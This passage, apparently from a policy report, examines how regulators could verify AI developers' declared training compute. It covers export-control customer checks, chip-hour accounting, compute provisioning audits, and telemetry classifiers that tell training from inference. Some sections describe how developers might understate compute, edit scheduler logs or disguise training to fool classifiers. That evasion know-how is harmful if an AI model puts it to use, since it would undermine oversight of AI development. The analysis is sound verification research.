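According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule's preamble also covers a data centre whose direct customer is from an unrestricted country, if that customer trains AI models for a restricted company, helps train them, or merely provides models to such a company. For example, if a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean firm that uses them to train a model for a client in Shanghai, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send the data centre more chips.

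This requires the operator to learn something about what its customer does with the chips and for whom, in addition to the customer's name and owners. Existing contracts may not give the operator the right to ask, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some operators will have to amend them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators obtain statements from customers about their intended uses, including model training. It also recommends contract terms that forbid restricted use and resale and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. The main texts of CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and OpenAI contain no such right to audit, so new leases abroad could be more transparent than the large ones already signed.

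#### When the data centre will not answer

Under export law, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. To keep sellers from avoiding knowledge by not asking, the rule includes a note to section 744.24 under which they are expected to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to produce it for BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control of the data centre's customers by people or companies in restricted countries. Sellers must also keep records of what they learned, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

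If the data centre will not or cannot give enough information, this "shall be considered a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller must resolve the doubt before the sale or obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls this "layered" KYC, because the chip seller reviews the data centre's checks.

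The presumption gives a data centre a strong commercial reason to keep good records, since one that does not provide information may be unable to buy more chips. A regulator of training compute could, for example, similarly presume that a developer has crossed 10^26 FLOP if its provider has no usable records for a cluster capable of that much. No current law on training compute includes such a presumption.

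The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre lawfully buys chips for European customers and later offers more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule does not define that phrase.

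#### Limits of the rule for checking declarations

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. If the developer in the running example leases its cluster in Texas, section 744.24 does not require the provider to check the developer's identity. If the cluster is in Norway, the operator will ask about ownership and may ask whether the developer supplies models to restricted companies. If the answers are reassuring, the operator has no duty under this section to report the developer's chip-hours or an estimate of its training compute to BIS.

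One narrow exception to the licence requirement does produce figures for individual customers. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, can be exempt if the supplier tells BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made. Katten warns that the preamble seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days. The reports would in any case describe systems that have little to do with large language models.

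The rule's legal basis may not hold either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers from Congress to control remote access. BIS now also maintains that a 2023 restriction already covered data centres where a restricted company had remote use of more than half the capacity. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about such past arrangements contestable. A successful challenge to the rule would remove the main legal reason for foreign data centres to collect these files.

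### When the developer owns the chips

A developer that runs its own cluster has no cloud provider to identify it. Egan and Heim leave open extending their scheme to large companies that use their own chips. These companies would monitor their own use and keep records as a cloud provider does. Egan and Heim think this would probably need new legal authority. The developer would still be keeping records on itself, so useful outside evidence has to come from the company that sold the chips or from a public register of large clusters.

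#### The seller's checks on the buyer

Chip sellers already have to be careful about whom they supply abroad. BIS lists warning signs for advanced chips, including a buyer with almost no online presence, a residential delivery address for more chips than one person could use, and an unknown installation site. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* counts eleven such red flags, including a customer's refusal to disclose where its headquarters or ultimate parent company is located. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

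For these checks, BIS lets sellers rely on what a customer tells them unless a red flag obliges them to verify it, although sellers may not deliberately avoid learning about problems. A developer with a famous name, a real data centre and an American parent would raise few red flags. The seller would then have a record of the buyer, the number and type of chips and the delivery address, which help establish the cluster's size, but no ongoing information about how the owner uses the chips.

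When BIS allows companies to sell chips to China, the buyer must also control access to them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, changed how the agency reviews these sales. One condition in the text filed with the Federal Register is that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The cluster's owner therefore identifies the users, and the verifier has to trust the owner's checks.

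The November 2026 rule gives BIS more direct information about some clusters that developers own. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. In return, the exporter must report the exempt shipments to BIS every month. According to Legal 500, the reports include the items, their TPP, the parties and the destination. If an American developer built the example cluster in Malaysia, BIS would therefore receive shipment figures adding up to 50,000 H100s from someone other than the developer. BIS would receive no such reports if the developer built the same cluster in Tennessee, because a domestic sale involves no export.

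#### Registers of large clusters

A verifier could use a register to learn that a cluster exists, whoever owns it. Until it was rescinded, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, this threshold is about 1.6 billion TPP, or roughly 101,000 H100s, which is more than 130 times the trigger in the November 2026 rule. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have turned the order's requirements into quarterly reports, but the rule was not final when the order ended.

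Malaysia may be moving in the same direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which gives no start date. A government could compare the two figures to look for undeclared chips. For example, a site that reported 10,000 chips but drew enough power for 50,000 might be under-reporting. The disclosures would be equally useful for leased and self-built clusters because neither figure depends on a cloud customer.

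| Duty | What a verifier could learn | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egan and Heim's KYC scheme | Customer, owners and amount of compute, above a high threshold | Proposal by researchers |
| Commerce Department's cloud rule of January 2024 | Identity of American providers' foreign customers | Proposed; present status unclear |
| Section 744.24 | Whether restricted companies use or control large amounts of capacity abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 |
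| Monthly reports on shipments to five countries | Chips, TPP, parties and destination, for recipients with an American parent | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110 | Location and capacity of clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule of September 2024 | Regular reports on large clusters and training runs | Proposed, not final when the order ended |
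| Malaysia's disclosures | GPU imports and power use of data centres | Announced in November 2026 |

None of the federal duties in the table is both in force and applicable to a self-built cluster in the United States. The seller will still have an invoice, which a regulator with the right powers could demand.

### Privacy, cost and competitiveness

Egan and Heim take the privacy objection seriously, citing Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI as a sign of how strongly the industry may resist. Many cloud companies advertise how little they can see of their customers' work, and some sell confidential computing for that reason. Egan and Heim would therefore limit the scheme to information a provider already has, such as chip type, chip-hours and how the customer wants its machines linked, and exclude code and data.

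Customer identity checks protect trade secrets reasonably well, but they don't show what the customer trained. They give less protection to the privacy of owners and senior staff, whose home addresses and identity numbers would go into a new set of files. The November 2026 rule adds another difficulty, because it requires a data centre to share details of its customer checks with its chip supplier, which may also supply the data centre's rivals.

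KYC is expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. But they argue that a high compute threshold would affect only a handful of customers and the few large providers able to serve them. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and the paperwork would be a small burden for a customer spending that much. They also expect most customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it, so providers should seldom face borderline cases.

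That is a good answer for their own scheme, as long as the threshold rises with the industry's training compute. They wrote when training compute was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would soon have covered many more developers. The answer works less well for section 744.24. Only a few data centres may need a licence, but an operator has to check the ownership of many more customers to find those with a Chinese parent. The trigger is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that each customer would have been allowed per year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 licensing framework that BIS never enforced.

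Egan and Heim accept that the United States could damage its own cloud industry by acting alone, because customers who value privacy might move to providers in countries with looser rules. They want other governments to adopt similar checks, as many have done for banks through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They also oppose a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, arguing that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after export.

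A verifier also has reason to worry about customers leaving. Egan and Heim want AI developers to stay with American cloud companies partly because American law can reach them there. If the government makes leasing burdensome but requires little of companies that buy their own chips, a developer with something to hide has a reason to buy chips instead of leasing them.

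## Compute accounting from chips and hours

From a provider's customer file, a verifier learns who had the chips. The next step is to work out how many operations those chips could have performed. The formula is short:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip would perform each second if it never had to wait. Chips often wait for data from their own memory or from other chips, which keeps utilisation well below 100%. Heim and colleagues call this kind of calculation compute accounting and describe a "theoretical" estimate, which starts from the hardware that the provider allocated to the customer, and an "empirical" estimate, which starts from measurements of what the hardware did.

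### Estimating from allocated hardware

The provider can make the theoretical estimate mostly from its billing records. It looks up which machines the customer had, adds up their peak speeds and multiplies the total by the time. Heim and colleagues also suggest using the network layout, which shows whether two machines could have worked on the same training run, and providers' measurements of the data entering and leaving a cluster, which may reveal that machines elsewhere took part.

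The peak speed is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the starred figures assume "sparsity", a technique in which developers set some of a model's parameters to zero so that the chip can skip the multiplications involving them. Without sparsity, the figures halve. Skipped multiplications shouldn't count as operations, so the right figure is the lower one, about 989 trillion (9.89×10^14) per second, which the European Commission (2025) also uses in a worked example. This figure applies to the SXM version of the chip, the usual choice for large clusters. The PCIe version, which fits a standard server slot, peaks at about 756 trillion, so an invoice that lists only "H100s" leaves the total uncertain by nearly a quarter.

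Assuming SXM chips, the cluster in the running example could perform at most:

50,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 4.3×10^26 FLOP

No real training run would come close to this. The total depends heavily on the utilisation, and published assumptions about it vary:

| Average utilisation over 100 days | Total FLOP | Significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21.1% | 9×10^25 | The declared run |
| 23.4% | 1×10^26 | The threshold in California and New York |
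| 34% | 1.5×10^26 | Rate assumed by Heim and colleagues for a large run |
| 40% | 1.7×10^26 | A middle assumption |
| 50% | 2.1×10^26 | Rate assumed in the European Commission's worked examples |
| 100% | 4.3×10^26 | Every chip at peak speed throughout |

The declared 9×10^25 FLOP is therefore possible, but the invoice is not enough to confirm it or to show that the run stayed under 10^26. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP on the 59th day. The declared run would take about 53 days at that rate, leaving 47 days in which the same chips could have performed another 8×10^25 FLOP. If the run did fill all 100 days, the true total of 1.005×10^26 FLOP would require 23.5% utilisation and the declared total 21.1%, a difference nobody could detect from a bill.

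The same arithmetic can show that a smaller customer did not reach 10^26 operations. H100s working at their 16-bit peak need about 28 million chip-hours to perform that many. A customer with fewer than about 11,700 H100s for 100 days therefore cannot have performed 10^26 16-bit operations on those chips, however good its software.

A strict limit also has to allow for 8-bit numbers, on which the H100 is twice as fast. The European Commission counts operations the same at any precision, and California's law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. A provider that doesn't know which precision its customer used has to assume the faster speed. This lowers the safe number of chips to about 5,850 and raises the example cluster's maximum to 8.5×10^26. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the safe numbers are a tenth as large, about 1,170 chips at 16 bits or 585 at 8 bits.

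Regulators can therefore use billing records to clear the many customers who rent a few hundred chips or, under the American thresholds, a few thousand. This lets a regulator with a small staff set aside most of a provider's customers without examining anyone's workload. But the developers that train the largest models rent far more chips, so billing records alone cannot clear them.

Published estimates of how many chips a run needs are also worth checking. Heim and colleagues state in a footnote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations. At a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second per chip, the customer would need about 38,000. The 60,000 figure implies a peak of only about 6.3×10^14.

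The slower PCIe version does not explain the gap, because it would require about 50,000 chips. Heim and colleagues may have assumed that an H100 is twice as fast as the older A100, which NVIDIA (2021) rates at 312 trillion operations per second. That would give about 60,600 chips, a closer match, though this is a guess. The difference matters in practice because a provider that investigated only customers with 60,000 chips or more would overlook a cluster of 40,000, which could pass the threshold in the same 90 days.

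### Estimating from measured use

An empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with readings from the hardware. A chip's performance counters record how many instructions it has executed, though the provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. The flow of data in and out of the chip's memory also indicates how much arithmetic the chip did. In a bare-metal lease, the provider would need the developer's help to get either measurement.

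Without that help, the provider can fall back on power readings. Power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so Heim and colleagues suggest calibrating the relationship for each device. The provider also has to check how a monitoring tool defines "utilisation". Some tools report the share of time that a chip was busy, but a chip can be busy while doing little arithmetic, for example while waiting for data from memory. Multiplying the peak speed by that percentage would give too high a total.

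Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even accurate measurements give only an upper limit on the training run's compute. If the counters in the example added up to 1.7×10^26 operations, the declared run would account for just over half, and the provider would need a way to tell training from other workloads to identify the rest.

A verifier also has to consider whether the developer could have tampered with the counters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips and ranks provider metadata and billing records among the most mature. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but these were built for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic regulation with cooperative providers but weak against an adversary.

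More secure meters exist only as designs. In one, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Another uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor the chip's instructions and data transfers without counting the same operation twice. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

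### Why the chips' total differs from an honest declaration

Even a perfect count of the cluster's operations would rarely match an honest declaration, because the rules exclude some of the work. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular anything that directly updates its parameters, but the exceptions can cover a large amount of compute.

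Experiments are probably the largest other use of compute. Egan and Heim estimate that developers use two to four times as much compute in total as the training itself takes, which would be 1.8 to 3.6×10^26 FLOP in the example. The low end is about what the cluster delivers at 40% utilisation, so the 47 spare days could have an innocent explanation. The European Commission excludes experiments, successful or failed, if their only contribution is what the researchers learn, but a provider sees the chips working whether or not the exclusion applies.

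Idle time, by contrast, makes an estimate based on a bill too high. A customer may hold chips for weeks before its software is ready, or keep some machines in reserve to replace broken ones. If a tenth of the cluster stood idle throughout, the invoice would be the same, but the remaining chips would perform 1.5×10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, not 1.7×10^26.

Failures make a run perform more operations than its token count implies. Developers save copies of a model during training, and when something breaks, they restart from the last copy and repeat the lost work. If the example run lost an average of two hours a day, the chips would perform about 9% more operations than the standard formula gives, for a total of 9.8×10^25. The European Commission's list of exclusions does not mention repeated work, so two careful developers might count it differently.

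A less obvious difference arises because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. During training, a chip first runs the text through the model, then uses intermediate results from that stage to calculate the adjustments. The chip can discard those results and compute them again when it needs them. Repeating the whole first stage raises the total from six operations per parameter for each token to eight.

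The European Commission excludes this recomputation. In the example, a declaration of 9×10^25 could therefore be correct under the European rules even though the chips performed 1.2×10^26 operations for that run alone. California's definition doesn't specify whether recomputation counts, and the answer could determine whether this developer's model is a frontier model.

#### Generated data and reinforcement learning

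Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. Under the European Commission's rule on private generated data, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

Generating training samples can take more compute than training on them. Suppose a developer generates ten samples of equal length for each one it keeps, using a model as large as the one being trained. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer uses about 20 operations per parameter for each token it keeps, and another six to train on that token. The standard formula counts only the training, so it would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

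Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem. The model writes several answers to a task, software or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The chips therefore alternate between running the model and training it. Utilisation often differs greatly between the two, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A single average rate for the cluster may therefore be quite inaccurate.

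The accounting rules count only part of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Updates to the model's parameters count, and generating the answers should count too, given the European Commission's general rule and its treatment of generated data. But the Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, including the reward models that score the answers. A developer may run all three jobs on the same cluster in the same hour, and only its own records would show how much compute each job used.

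### Principles for a stricter count

Developers with an incentive to report a low figure can exploit exclusions like these. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles that would make this harder. The most important is to count all the money and compute that went into developing the system, whether or not it was directly part of the final training run.

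Casper and colleagues are most concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the compute for training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used in producing V3. If a developer used 9×10^25 FLOP to train an unreleased teacher and 2×10^25 to train a student that it releases, Casper and colleagues would count at least 1.1×10^26 for the student. According to their comparison, a draft of the European Commission's guidelines also supported counting teacher models. The final guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but count the compute it uses to generate private data.

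| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Counted |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Counted |
| Generating private training data | Counted, including discarded samples | Counted |
| Research whose only result is what people learn | Excluded | A grey area that the developer should explain |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Excluded if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
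| Using another organisation's existing open model or data | Public generated data excluded; weights built into the model counted | Excluded |

Casper and colleagues exclude open resources from the compute count because records for these resources are often poor and anyone can use them. But they suggest that regulators may want an exception for resources the developer itself released shortly before, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and continue training it with the count reset to zero.

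They would exempt safety work because developers would have a reason to run fewer tests for dangerous abilities if those tests counted toward a threshold. They admit that the line between safety work and capability work is often unclear, so they would require the developer to justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check. They also accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, and want regulators to update the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

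Another principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that training missed by one can still be covered by the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid for them but may not know how much compute producing them took.

Itemised reporting is the most valuable principle for verification. The developer would list each activity in data preparation, training and testing, with its purpose, the calculation, any estimates and the total. A verifier could then compare the sum with the provider's records. Suppose the developer in the example reported 9×10^25 for the main run, 3×10^25 for experiments and 1×10^25 for safety tests. If the provider had measured 1.7×10^26 on the cluster, the developer would have to explain the remaining 4×10^25.

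A broad count is also easier than a narrow one to compare with chip-hours. For each exclusion, the verifier must subtract some compute from the provider's total, and usually only the developer knows how much. Casper and colleagues concede that detailed reports would add to the burden on developers and might expose sensitive information if a regulator's security failed.

### How the two methods check each other

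The European Commission lets developers choose between two methods. One, the "hardware-based approach", is the formula at the start of this section. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster contains several types of chip, the developer uses their weighted average speed. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model for 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50% takes about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

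The "architecture-based approach" multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, this reduces to the standard formula. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties whichever method they use, and a verifier should ask for that documentation early.

A comparison of the two estimates is only as good as the independence of their inputs, and this is where leasing helps:

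| Input | Who holds it in a lease | Who holds it for a self-built cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters and training tokens | Developer | Developer |
| Number of chips | Provider | Developer; the chip vendor knows how many it sold |
| Time | Provider, for the hours held | Developer |
| Peak speed | Published by the chip maker | Published by the chip maker |
| Utilisation | Developer; also the provider if it can read the machines | Developer |

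In the example, the developer reports 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, and the provider reports 50,000 chips and 100 days. Setting the two compute estimates equal gives a utilisation of 21%. The verifier can ask the developer whether that is correct. If the training logs show 40% for the whole period, the token count is too low or the chips were also used for something else. If the developer answers that the run took only 53 days, it has to account for the other 47 days.

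Processing 30 trillion tokens in 100 days means about 69 tokens per second for each chip, whereas at 40% utilisation each chip would process about 132. An auditor who knew the model's design could train it briefly on a few H100s to see which speed is more plausible. This small test would probably run somewhat faster than the full cluster, because large clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns.

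This comparison makes a big lie difficult. A developer that had performed 2.1×10^26 operations on the cluster at 50% utilisation would have to log less than half the true speed or invent weeks of idle time. The comparison is much less effective against the small lie in the example, which only requires the developer to understate its utilisation by 2.4 percentage points. The European Commission's 30% tolerance would cover a discrepancy several times larger.

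For a self-built cluster, the comparison is weaker because the developer supplies almost all the evidence. The vendor's invoice may show that the developer bought 50,000 chips, and a verifier may be able to estimate the number from physical evidence. But no lease limits the owner's use of the chips to 100 days. At peak speed, the example cluster could perform 10^26 operations in just over 23 days and 1.6×10^27 in a year. Without a reliable record of how long a training run lasted, the upper limit on its compute keeps rising for as long as the developer has the chips.

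None of the main regulators routinely makes this kind of comparison. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all relied on self-reported compute figures and none had an independent technical mechanism for verifying them.

### Compute provisioning audits

The closest thing to a ready-made procedure comes from export control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten checks that could be in place within about a year. One of them, the "compute provisioning audit", would establish how many operations a cloud provider had supplied to each customer. They designed it for a possible future rule that would let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limited how much compute they sold to certain customers. The same figures would help check a declaration of training compute.

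The audit has four steps:

1. The cloud provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period and links them to each customer. It adds readings of utilisation or power where it has them.
2. The provider calculates each customer's compute by multiplying peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips. If it cannot measure utilisation, it uses a default rate or infers the compute from power consumption.
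3. The provider adds up all of the customer's jobs and compares the result with the total chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, the provider submits the totals with supporting records to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

The cloud provider does most of the work itself, and no outsider is involved until BIS or the auditor receives the report. How independent the check is therefore depends on how closely the recipient examines the underlying records. Avellar and Grunewald note that no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. The online platform where providers would submit their reports is also only a proposal.

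They rate the audit "novel", since nobody currently uses it to verify compliance with export controls. They rate its effectiveness "medium", meaning it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They also call it "relatively invasive" and would limit it to customers above some number of chip-hours per quarter in high-risk jurisdictions. All of these ratings are their own judgements and are not based on tests. They rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections "high", but inspections only establish that the chips are where they should be.

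The default utilisation rate would matter a great deal to a regulator. Suppose the provider in the example could not measure utilisation and used a default of 40%. It would report 1.7×10^26 FLOP for a customer that had declared, perhaps honestly, a run of 9×10^25. With a default of 20%, it would report 8.5×10^25 and would not flag the run even if it had exceeded the threshold. A better report would give the chip-hours, peak speed and assumed rate separately, so that the regulator could repeat the calculation with other values. A 100-day run could also span two half-yearly reports, and the regulator would have to add the figures together.

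The third step is somewhat useful on its own because it shows how many billed chip-hours the job records don't account for. If the customer's recorded jobs total 70 million chip-hours and the provider billed 120 million, the remaining 50 million were idle or missing from the logs. Such a gap could be normal in a take-or-pay lease. On bare metal, the provider may have no job records, so the comparison would depend on the customer's logs.

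The main limitation, which Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, is that most of their mechanisms rely to some degree on documents that the exporter or chip owner could falsify. Like Egan and Heim, they propose that providers share information to catch customers who split their work among several providers. They argue that an evadable check can still be worthwhile, because each one makes cheating harder. This is a reasonable argument for export control, where the added difficulty may deter a smuggler, but it helps less with a declaration just below a threshold, where the developer has to hide only a tenth of one run.

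### What an owner's job logs could add

A developer that owns its cluster has no provider to audit, but it usually has logs more detailed than a provider's bill. Large clusters use a job scheduler, a program that decides which machines run each task. Its log normally records who submitted each job, when the job started and stopped, how many chips it used and whether it failed.

With such a log, a verifier could replace the figure of 120 million chip-hours with a list of jobs. In the example, the log might contain a main run on 48,000 chips for 55 days, a dozen restarts after failures, several hundred small experiments and three weeks of running finished models for customers. The verifier could apply the formula to the main run alone. At 40% utilisation, 48,000 chips perform about 9×10^25 operations in 55 days. This estimate would support the declaration far better than an invoice could.

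The log contains chip-hours rather than operations, so the verifier still needs the utilisation. The developer also names its own jobs, so a job labelled as an evaluation might be a training run.

The larger difficulty is that the developer's own staff run the scheduler. A developer willing to understate its tokens could also delete a job from the scheduler's log or shorten its recorded duration, and in a self-built cluster no other company would hold a copy to check it against. The log would be stronger evidence if a provider ran the scheduler and kept its own copy, as can happen in a managed lease. In a bare-metal lease, the developer may well run its own scheduler, and the log is then little more reliable than in a self-built cluster.

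A developer that owns its cluster could make its logs more credible by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of them with an outside party every day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The outside party would not see the logs themselves, so the developer's secrets would be safe. A verifier that later received the logs could check them against the fingerprints to confirm that they had not changed since the deposit. The developer could still have entered false information from the start, but it could not edit the logs undetected after learning what the verifier wanted to know.

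## Telling training from other workloads

A verifier can use chip-hours and utilisation to limit how much computation a customer could have done, but cannot tell from them how much of it was training. At 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for just over half of what the example cluster can do in 100 days. The rest might be inference for customers, which does not count towards the thresholds, or training for a second model. A verifier who knew that the chips were used for training on only 55 of the 100 days could lower the limit on training compute from 1.7×10^26 operations to 9.4×10^25, below the American threshold.

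Workload classification tries to distinguish training from other workloads by external signs such as power draw and memory use, without reading the developer's code. It would be even more useful for self-built clusters than for leased ones, because no lease limits the days of use.

### What training looks like

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips run a batch of text through the model, work backwards through it to calculate how each parameter should change, exchange the results, and update the parameters. Inference needs only the first of these steps. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same number of tokens, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

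Gargiulo and Kulp found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that the most recognisable part of a training cycle is the update at its end. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units do less work and the chip's power draw briefly dips.

In a large training cluster, thousands of chips go through the same cycle together about once a second, computing and then exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements, in which computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Over hours and days the load is steady, because the cycle repeats for weeks. The load of a cluster that serves users is less regular, because requests arrive at random and vary in length.

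Network traffic can also help tell training from serving users. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data in every cycle, but little needs to enter or leave the cluster once the training text is in local storage. A cluster that serves users constantly receives requests and sends answers. External traffic is less helpful for identifying bulk inference, such as testing a model on thousands of questions or generating training data, because no outside users are involved. Bulk inference can also repeat a regular cycle, which makes it one of the harder workloads to tell from training.

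A single measurement is rarely enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference set-ups on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a classifier has to use patterns over time.

### The chips' own readings

NVIDIA's chips continually output routine readings of their own condition, and Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these are enough to recognise training. They used nine readings, each taken once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. None of the nine reveals the model, the training data or the code, and collecting them does not measurably slow the customer's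 work. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers used for a similar task added at least 1,200% to the running time.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of which they had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and used these to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

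Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs withheld while they built it. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When they built it with data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised workloads.

Disguised work was a harder test. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises, rebuilt the classifier with examples of them, and then invented new ones. The classifier most easily caught disguises that involved several GPUs, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% even when it had no examples of that kind. This is encouraging because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

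The disguises were hardest to detect in the last round, when the evader could examine the classifier's internal workings. The classifier detected only 43% to 87% of the disguised work when it had not been trained on that type of disguise, and all of it after Rahman and Tajdari added examples. They compare this round to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. A provider or regulator that uses such a classifier therefore has good reason to keep it secret and update it often.

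None of their tests used more than eight GPUs in one machine, and the example cluster is more than 6,000 times larger. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, compared with 500 billion in the example. They tested only NVIDIA chips, so the results do not cover Google's own chips. They expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication, but this expectation, though plausible, is untested.

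### False alarms

Because most jobs in a commercial cloud are not secret training runs, even an error rate of 3.06% can make most alarms false. Suppose a provider has 10,000 innocent jobs and judges each one from a single 30-second window. It should expect about 306 false alarms. If ten hidden training jobs were also running, the classifier would probably catch all ten, but only about one alarm in 30 would be genuine. The provider would have to question some 300 customers who had done nothing wrong, or ignore most of its alarms.

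The 3.06% false-alarm rate applies to each window, and continuous monitoring of a long job covers many windows. A chip that never trained would fill 288,000 windows in 100 days and produce about 8,800 false alarms. The provider could instead flag a chip only when, for example, most windows in an hour look like training. This rule would eliminate nearly all false alarms if errors were scattered at random.

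The errors are probably not scattered at random, however. An inference job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. In the worst case, all the errors would come from a few kinds of job that always look like training, and the provider would still wrongly suspect about 306 jobs after a month of observation. A provider would need to measure the error rate for whole jobs on its own customers' work to find out where its cloud lies between these extremes. Rahman and Tajdari note that their tests left out some common workloads, including inference for many users at once.

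The chip-hour records from the provider's bills rule out customers with too few chips to reach the threshold, so the provider only has to classify the work of the few that remain. Suppose 20 customers remain and ten of them are training large models. At the same error rates, the provider should expect about ten genuine alarms and less than one false alarm.

The provider can also adjust how readily the classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a provider would probably prefer fewer, to avoid troubling paying customers. If a law left the setting to the provider, commercial pressure would therefore push the provider to choose one that misses more training.

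### Tenants and owners

The accuracy figures assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader, and their control over the readings differs.

A cloud tenant runs its own programs on rented chips but does not control the host machine's operating system, hypervisor or hardware. If the provider's software takes the nine readings on the host, the tenant can change its workload to produce different readings, but it cannot falsify them. The tests of disguised training fairly represent what a tenant could do. In the running example, the provider could collect readings from all 50,000 chips, compile a timeline of which were training, and compare it with the declaration.

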